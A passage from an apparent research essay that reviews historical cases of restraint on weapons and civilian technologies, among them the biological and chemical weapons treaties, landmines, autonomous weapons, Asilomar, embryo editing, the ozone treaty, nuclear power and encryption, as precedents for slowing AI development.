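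A limit between two rivals became less attractive to one of them when a third grew stronger. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two companies pace each other successfully, excludes that possibility. A ceiling on nuclear weapons is also easier to accept because more warheads add little once a state can be sure of retaliating after any attack. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a state's power.

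### Germ weapons without inspectors, gas with them

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. The United States sacrificed little by doing so. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons unreliable on a battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they saw no advantage in showing poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned development, production and stockpiling, but provided no inspectors.

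The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

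The episode complicates the explanation that states limit weapons they consider of little value. American officials thought biological weapons were nearly useless, while Soviet officials thought they were worth the largest such programme in history. Nixon's decision did not reassure Moscow. Some veterans of the Soviet programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If a state gives up a weapon without allowing verification, its rivals may not believe it.

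Diplomats spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies. A laboratory that grows germs for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and needs little space to do it, so inspectors would have needed extensive access to learn anything useful.

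Chemical weapons need larger quantities of material, which inspectors can find and measure more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them under international inspection. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, where owners can cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

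This record doesn't show how much inspection mattered, because the members negotiated the second treaty as the Cold War ended, when the largest owners of poison gas already regarded much of it as an ageing hazard. But inspectors gave each owner grounds to believe that the others were destroying their stockpiles too.

Inspectors could not guarantee that states had declared all their chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate that year. In 2018, months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock, an attacker in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent that Britain traced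 to Russia. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

In the Syrian case, investigators detected the violation and named the violator, but the Security Council imposed no penalty. Coe and Vaynman's condition assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the reward for compliance. If a powerful ally can prevent that loss, better detection deters very little.

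### Deterrence or taboo

Most of the major armies of the Second World War owned poison gas, but Germany, Britain and the United States did not use it against each other in battle. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers. In all three cases the victims had little or no gas to retaliate with, which closely fits the deterrence explanation.

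In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that fear of retaliation alone does not explain why states refrained from using gas. In the Second World War, air forces on both sides burned cities even though they expected reprisals, yet they did not use gas. Price attributes this restraint to a long-standing belief that poison is an illegitimate way to fight. The taboo did not prevent later chemical attacks by Syria and Russia, but its influence is visible in their denials, since they would have had little reason to deny using ordinary shells.

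In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald makes the related argument that American leaders increasingly regarded using nuclear weapons as unthinkable. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, although neither enemy could have retaliated in kind. A critic can answer that American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint, such as a shortage of suitable targets, the danger of drawing in the Soviet Union or China, and the risk of encouraging other states to build bombs. All these motives favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from these cases how much moral revulsion contributed.

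However strong the nuclear taboo is, it applies only to using the weapons. It did not stop ten states from building them or the superpowers from making tens of thousands. If a technology might cause a disaster during development, a norm against using the finished product would come too late to prevent it.

### Landmines when the threat returned

A taboo that restrains states should hold when the banned weapon becomes useful again. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine made antipersonnel mines useful again, which tested the Ottawa Convention of 1997. The convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. Campaigners had won the ban by publicising how mines harm civilians long after wars end.

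Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the convention in 2025 and 2026. They were the first countries to withdraw. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and has discussed exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the convention in 2012.

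Ukraine could not lawfully leave the convention, because a member that withdraws while at war remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has made and laid new mines, including some that drones can deliver. Russia never joined and has used mines extensively.

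These decisions favour the low-value explanation. The countries closest to Russia had accepted the ban while an invasion seemed unlikely, and they dropped it once an invasion seemed possible. But it is unclear how much the mines would help them. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026) reports a complaint by Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International that nobody had produced data during Poland's withdrawal showing that such mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. A government that feels threatened may abandon a limit because the weapon might help, even if nobody has shown that it does.

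Human Rights Watch counts 162 states that remain bound by the mine ban treaty, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. Norway has also stayed, although it borders Russia. These cases suggest that the norm still influences some governments under threat, but most of the 162 face no likely invasion and give up little by staying. The 35 states outside the treaty include China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

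The norm influenced even the United States, which restricted its own use of mines for years without joining the treaty. The Trump administration reversed those limits in 2025. American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026, according to the campaigners' annual report, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

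### Autonomous weapons

Governments are still arguing over whether to limit weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members, any of which can block a decision. In 1995 the members used the treaty to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had brought them into general service. Soldiers had many other ways to disable an enemy, and the ban did not cover range-finding and targeting lasers.

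Autonomous weapons are much harder to give up. Jamming a drone's radio link can make it useless unless it can find and strike its target on its own, so armies fighting in Ukraine have a direct reason to want autonomy. Cheating on a ban would also be hard to detect, since a drone that asks its operator before firing can look just like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first kind into the second. Inspectors would need to examine the software and the records of its use, which few armies would show to a rival. The underlying technology also has many civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian products.

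After more than ten years of discussion, the members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), diplomats told reporters that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

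The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

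That vote may be weak evidence of restraint, because a state can support negotiations without giving up any weapons. The moral case against "killer robots" has persuaded many governments, but not three that make and use advanced weapons. InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers think states should be ready to consider talks outside the UN framework. Supporters of a landmine ban began such talks in 1996, after members of the same 1980 convention had agreed only to partial restrictions on mines. They had a treaty within about a year, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign it.

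## Profitable civilian technologies that were slowed or stopped

Since companies must obey the law, restraint should be easier to enforce on civilian technology than on weapons. But it is often harder to recognise, because companies also routinely drop products that are unprofitable.

### Gene splicing and the Asilomar rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying tumour virus genes might escape from a laboratory and spread among people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments the group thought most dangerous. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the basic technique. As far as anyone knows, everybody who could have done the experiments waited.

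The full pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most agreed to resume the research under strict guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In mid-1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, issued rules that required tighter containment for riskier experiments and banned a few.

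On the day the rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a stricter measure, a ban on all gene splicing, which would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). The council settled for a months-long pause on the riskier experiments, followed by a local safety law.

Scientists who paused their work in 1974 risked losing a discovery to someone less scrupulous, but they had hardly any revenue to lose. The commercial stakes soon grew. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. By 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team working with natural human genes had to go to a British military laboratory to get the containment that the NIH required. Genentech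 and its academic partners built their gene from chemicals, which the rules restricted much less, and they made the insulin first.

The NIH began to loosen the rules in the late 1970s, then loosened them rapidly in the early 1980s as the new industry grew. Historians disagree about why. Xconomy gives the usual explanation, that laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers never appeared. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) gives much more weight to commercial interests and to scientists' lobbying against regulation. The safety record and the commercial interests both favored looser rules, so nobody can say whether the rules would have held if the dangers had been real and the industry still profitable.

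The episode probably delayed research by two or three years at most. Part of that delay came from an oversight, since the 1976 rules included no clear procedure for revising them.

Asilomar is a better precedent for restraint among scientists than among companies. According to OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the participants had academic research in mind, and regulators wrote standards for industry's products later. The NIH could withhold grants from a university that broke its rules, but it had no similar power over a private company. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, written after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of safety. It adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back.

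### Edited embryos and cloned babies

Doctors already edit the genes of some patients, whose children don't inherit the changes. Editing an embryo can alter every cell of the future person, including eggs or sperm, so that person's children can inherit the changes. Many countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

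Despite the ban on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made the practice a specific crime. No other team has credibly announced such a birth. His violation didn't start a race, probably because he had gained nothing that other scientists or countries needed to match.

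The others may not have given up much. Couples who carry an inherited disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and many scientists question whether editing them is necessary, as Hoodline (2025) reports. Testing doesn't help everyone. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a New York couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who went through several rounds of fertility treatment, obtained one embryo without the mutation that causes cancer in her family, and lost the pregnancy. They have invested in an embryo-editing company and given it three embryos with the mutation for research.

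The medical market consists mostly of couples like them. Far more parents might pay for taller or cleverer children, but those traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, and nobody knows how to edit them safely.

Investors began to take embryo editing seriously in 2025. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups with ambitions in the field, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Before co-founding Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Gene therapies for people already born routinely cost millions.

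Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which is testing gene-editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. She told NPR that she hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift its ban. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, doubts that such companies are honest about their aims and thinks their real business is improving babies. Tie denies this.

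A company may not need Congress to permit embryo editing if it can work abroad. A reporter told KQED that Preventive has explored working in other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. The work needs little more than a fertility clinic and a good laboratory, so one permissive country could serve customers from everywhere else. The ban remains in place despite one violation and the arrival of investors, but $30 million is tiny compared with the rewards Amodei describes for AI.

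Human cloning, one of Grace's examples, is an even weaker test of restraint. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only success in 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds for a child. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries did the same. The US Congress never passed a ban because members couldn't agree on whether to forbid cloning embryos for research as well, yet nobody has produced a verified cloned baby there either. Companies clone pets, horses and cattle for customers. Revulsion at human cloning surely helped keep them from offering it, but so did the failure rate and the small number of likely buyers.

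### How the ozone treaty held

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were valuable industrial chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Governments then negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which opened for signature in 1987 and took effect in 1989. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members later agreed to end production in industrial countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

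The Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). This is the clearest success among the civilian cases, though historians have argued over how much of it was due to the producers' own interests.

DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the market in the late 1970s. It identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But the substitute was more expensive to make, and DuPont cut back its research when new regulation seemed unlikely. In March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) describes nearly two decades of wavering before that decision.

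Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont better markets for new chemicals. Smith (1998) reports that other companies in the industry's lobbying group felt betrayed by DuPont's change of position, while shareholders considered it a wise way to maximise long-term profit. Falkner (2005) describes how the leading chemical companies first opposed a binding treaty, then supported one and raced each other to sell CFC substitutes.

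Other historians put more weight on public pressure. Substitutes were not ready for many uses in 1987, and producers disputed the science until a ban looked likely. The two accounts can be reconciled, because an expensive substitute sells only if customers can't buy the cheap original. DuPont therefore stood to profit from a treaty mainly because governments were already threatening to regulate. The company also had less to lose than its market share suggests, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its total revenue.

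Industrial countries agreed to stop most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, by 2005, but American strawberry growers kept using it under exemptions for about another decade. *Critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* finds that Americans lacked an economic incentive to give it up.

Even countries without a producer like DuPont had a reason to join, because the treaty made staying out expensive. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later stop selling to them, and they could also refuse products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore reduced the market open to countries that stayed out. Once enough countries had joined, even one that cared little about ozone did better by joining than by staying out. In the terms used earlier, the trade rules turned a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game.

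Members also set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for the change, and gave them extra time to make it. China and India joined soon afterwards. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that only 46 countries ratified at first, but they included all the major producers, and every country had joined by 2009. Since the trade penalties and the payments began at about the same time, it is hard to say which did more to persuade countries to join.

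Compliance was good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of it to eastern China. Scientists could detect the violation without inspecting factories because the gas drifted across the border. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

Fossil fuels have been harder to restrain than ozone-depleting chemicals. They still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, many states depend on their revenue, and for decades no substitute could replace most of their uses at a similar price. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The convention lacks trade penalties like those in the ozone treaty. Robert Reinstein negotiated for the United States on both problems,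 and an account based on his oral history by the diplomatic history group ADST contrasts industry's role in the ozone talks with climate talks that involved only government representatives. However, oil companies had no equivalent of DuPont's patent, so inviting them might not have produced the same result.

### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s aircraft manufacturers expected most long flights to become supersonic. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US Air Force and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeatedly flew jets over Oklahoma City to show that these booms were harmless. The booms instead broke windows and provoked a public backlash, as Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026) recounts. In 1973 the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over American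 land.

The American supersonic airliner program had ended two years before the FAA issued its ban in March 1973. The government had been paying most of the development cost, and Congress stopped the money in March 1971 after a campaign about noise, pollution and expense. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the Anglo-French Concorde in January 1973.

Concorde could still fly supersonically across the Atlantic, where booms bothered few people. Despite heavy government subsidies and return fares of $7,000, only the British and French national airlines ever bought it. A fatal crash in 2000 drove away many customers, and the last Concorde retired in 2003. The Soviet Union, whose leaders had less reason to fear complaints about noise, carried passengers on its own supersonic airliner for only about seven months before withdrawing it in 1978. This suggests that supersonic travel would have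 stayed a small business even without a ban.

But the ban on supersonic flight over land probably made supersonic airliners even less profitable. It removed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, so manufacturers had fewer sales over which to spread their development costs. It also limited speed rather than noise, which gave engineers little reason to design a quieter aircraft. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency acknowledged in 1973 that flight without a boom reaching the ground might one day be possible, but it kept the speed limit for more than 50 years. Cost explains most of why development stopped in the 1970s, while the ban matters more for recent decades, when computers made quieter designs practical.

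In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December. The FAA published a proposal seven months after that deadline, on 2 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Under the proposal, an airline could fly supersonically over land if it showed that the pressure from any boom would stay below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. Concorde's boom reached 1.94, nearly 18 times as much. The proposal would therefore still protect people from loud booms, but would no longer assume that every supersonic flight makes one.

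Boom Supersonic, an American start-up whose research underlies the proposed limit, reported 130 orders and preorders in 2024. The company relies on flying in weather conditions that bend the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom still has to get an airliner certified, and the FAA has yet to write the remaining rules, including one on take-off and landing noise. Environmental and anti-noise groups have signalled that they will oppose the change, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

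It is too early to say that larger potential rewards have overcome the restraint on supersonic flight, because nobody has shown that the rewards are larger. Political enthusiasm and better engineering came first. The FAA's proposal also includes the aim of making the United States the leader in supersonic aviation, so a decision that was once mostly about noise now also involves national rivalry.

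### Nuclear power

American electricity companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered over the next five years. For decades afterwards, the only new American reactors to open were ones ordered before the collapse. The collapse began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for it. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, points out that construction starts worldwide had been declining since 1975, and argues that nuclear power has never been competitive.

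Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than companies had expected, and high interest rates hurt projects that took a decade to finish. Nuclear reactors were also becoming far more expensive, though people disagree about how much of the increase regulation caused.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of American data and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although experience usually makes things cheaper. "Soft" costs, such as supervising workers, contributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts the share from all indirect costs at 72% and links many of them to changing rules. For example, a 1971 court decision led to new requirements for 88 reactors already in planning, construction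 or licensing. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it.

Indirect costs also include bad planning and idle workers, so those figures do not show that regulation caused 72% of the increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of this. Labour productivity at recent plants was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

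Public opposition also worked partly by raising costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that American states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This makes general inflation or bad management a less likely explanation for the difference, but it doesn't prove that protesters caused it.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident is a better test because it changed opinion suddenly in countries with very different governments. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) finds that growth in the number of reactors fell sharply afterwards, especially in democracies. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel interests became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power in Congress. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*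 (Qian, 2023) traces the slowdown to construction delays and finds that it was worse in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. In these cases, the fossil fuel industry may have paid for restraint on nuclear power.

Restraining nuclear power did harm. Qian finds that nuclear capacity reduces coal power and air pollution, and that delays kept older and less safe reactors in use. The harm was more visible in Germany, which closed its last three working reactors in April 2023, soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. The German government made a political decision to give up something valuable. The American slowdown is harder to classify, since many officials, judges and protesters made reactors more expensive to build, but none of them decided to stop nuclear power.

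AI has increased the commercial incentive to run nuclear plants. Its developers need large amounts of electricity for data centres at all hours, and some will pay extra for a supply without carbon emissions. The owners of three closed American plants are trying to restart them. Nobody has previously restarted a reactor that was already being decommissioned. The table draws on KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* and Jacobs's *Big Tech's AI boom is reviving America's nuclear power debate*.

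| Plant | Closed | Main reason for closing | Buyer of the power | Planned restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crane (Three Mile Island Unit 1)** | 2019 | Losing money; state refused a subsidy | Microsoft | 2027 |
| **Duane Arnold, Iowa** | 2020 | Wind and other sources were cheaper | Google | Early 2029 |
| **Palisades, Michigan** | 2022 | Cheap gas and flat demand | Rural utilities | By March 2027 |

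These plants had licences to continue and closed because their power cost too much, not as an act of restraint. Their revival therefore mainly shows that companies will reopen a plant when customers pay more. Taxpayers are also helping, through federal loans of up to $4.4 billion. Restarts can still go wrong. At Palisades, the owner paused fuel loading after one fuel assembly tilted.

New reactors are a better test because some states had restrained them. In April 2026 New Jersey lifted a 50-year de facto moratorium, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). New York, which once opposed renewing the Indian Point plant's licence, now wants five gigawatts of new nuclear power. Trump aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In January 2026 Meta agreed to buy up to 6.6 gigawatts from existing and future plants, as Mondaq's *Nuclear Industry Kicks Off 2026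 With Major Public And Private Sector Announcements* (2026) reports.

Political restraints on nuclear power have weakened quickly as demand for electricity has grown, but reactors are still expensive to build. The latest two large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and $18 billion over budget. They cost about $15,000 per kilowatt, roughly five times as much as reactors in South Korea. Unless costs fall, the United States may build few reactors even without moratoriums.

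Safety critics worry about what regulators will allow before deciding on a reactor restart. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the owner of the Three Mile Island plant store new fuel there while the restart was still under review. Eric Epstein, a local campaigner, took this as a sign that approval was "a done deal", but the commission said its review was continuing, according to The National's *Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward* (2026).

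### Mirror life, solar geoengineering and encryption

Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and urged others not to create them. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

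Researchers who stop working toward living mirror cells now give up grants and a scientific ambition, but no company loses a product. The main commercial interest is in individual mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs, and the signatories did not ask anyone to stop making those. Collingridge thought restraint was easiest at this stage. If drug companies later find that living mirror cells are the cheapest way to make such molecules, restraint will be harder to maintain.

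Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Harvard researchers planned a small balloon experiment but cancelled a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and from environmental groups. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles. Opponents stopped the experiment because they feared what it might lead to, though its direct physical effects would have been negligible.

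Efforts to restrain solar geoengineering faced little commercial resistance, since a company can't charge individual customers for cooling the planet. Only governments are likely to buy the technology, and none has. Stardust, a start-up that hopes to sell it to them, nevertheless raised $60 million in 2025. A government facing severe heat might also value geoengineering far more than any government does today.

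Encryption is the clearest case of failed restraint. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys, so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Software companies wanted to sell secure products abroad as business moved online. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student using a network of 250 computers found the right one in three and a half hours.

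US export controls did not keep strong encryption from spreading. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP reached the internet in 1991 and was soon in use abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years, then dropped the case. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. American companies were losing sales to competitors that the rules didn't cover, and in January 2000 the government abandoned most of the restrictions. Some systems continued to support the weakened encryption made for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

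Anyone with a computer could write or copy encryption software, but training a frontier AI model takes a large data centre. The failure to control encryption is therefore a stronger warning about trying to stop finished AI models from spreading than about limiting who can train them.

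## Studies that compare many cases

The ozone treaty worked and the controls on encryption failed, so writers can usually find a precedent that supports their argument about AI. Several researchers have tried to avoid relying on single precedents by collecting and comparing many cases.

### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gathered about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, decided against or abandoned. They include restraint by a single actor, restraint by several actors together, and restraint forced by an outsider. Maas rated each case for the strength of the restraint and for how well it would transfer to advanced AI. He called the ratings subjective and the list preliminary, since many cases still needed proper investigation.

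*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a selection of cases, some of which are long delays. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The investors arguably showed restraint, but the weavers did not, since nobody had thought of the shuttle.

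In other cases, people decided against the technology. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

Maas found a mixture of motives. Some actors thought the technology unworkable or too expensive, and others were caught up in political instability or infighting. Only a few cases involved public pressure, treaty obligations or genuine concern about risk. Those cases matter most for AI, because a project that ends because it is too expensive would have ended without anyone's restraint. The motives are also open to dispute. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. Weak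 batteries are at least as plausible a cause, and if they were the main one, the case doesn't belong on a list of examples of restraint.

Like Grace's list of examples, Maas's list can't show how often restraint succeeds. The nuclear weapons cases come closest to supporting an estimate. Maas counts between 31 and 38 weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and ten states have built a bomb. If each programme belonged to a different state, roughly 70% ended without a bomb. But that figure gives the same weight to a government that briefly considered a bomb as to a government that spent years trying to build one. Counting only serious efforts would lower the rate.

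Maas thinks there have been more cases than anyone has recorded. An abandoned project may leave only an obscure footnote, and people who later come across it tend to assume the technology could never have worked. His later essay *No True Scotland* borrows an illustration from the writer Benjamin Breen. In the second century, builders in what is now Peshawar put up wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall. Lightning eventually burned them down, so they are missing from most people's picture of the ancient world. Maas argues that historians of technology should accept evidence even from remote societies like that one.

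His generous rule is a good way to find out what is possible, but the sample it produces can't be used to calculate odds. Missing records can also bias the count the other way, since few people write down failed attempts to stop a technology.

According to Maas, states and companies found it easier to hold back on their own when a technology needed long development with an uncertain reward, offered no profitable uses along the way, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. He judged these features weak or absent in AI. He also thought AI lacked many of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible, and he recommended studying restraint as a backup strategy.

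### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, used a stricter test, looking for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to develop or deploy a technology but refused, hesitated or showed caution. Jeffrey Heninger studied solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from these three cases in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, but warned that his writing sounded more confident than he was.

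Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa attributes much of the restraint to social norms that back up regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators also have more reason to block a technology than to approve it, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is small. The number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years after the climate scientist Paul Crutzen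 broke a taboo by writing about it in 2006.

He also found that blocking a technology's use can slow its improvement. Nuclear reactors became cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number built. The resulting lack of practice helped keep them expensive.

Korzekwa is mainly unsure whether anybody was really tempted. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses. He can't say whether the temptation in these cases was worth closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He also estimates that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules explained only part of the cost increase they studied, so regulation may have restrained nuclear power less than he estimates.

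Anyone who judges the strength of an incentive after the event can overestimate or underestimate it. Adding up a technology's benefits to everyone overstates what the decision-makers gave up. A technology they dropped can also look worthless in hindsight, because nobody found out what it would have been worth. A better measure would be what the decision-makers wrote and spent before they decided.

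Korzekwa expects the power of norms to carry over to AI, but with some large reservations. AI already has a big research community whose members have invested their careers in it. An inspector can tell early on that somebody is building a reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everybody, so a norm as strong as the one on nuclear safety could still be too weak. He also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which makes the temptation to build it stronger.

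### How often arms control has worked

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, cover more cases in less depth. Their summary has 44 entries, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and gives a verdict on each. Grouping those verdicts produces this count:

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
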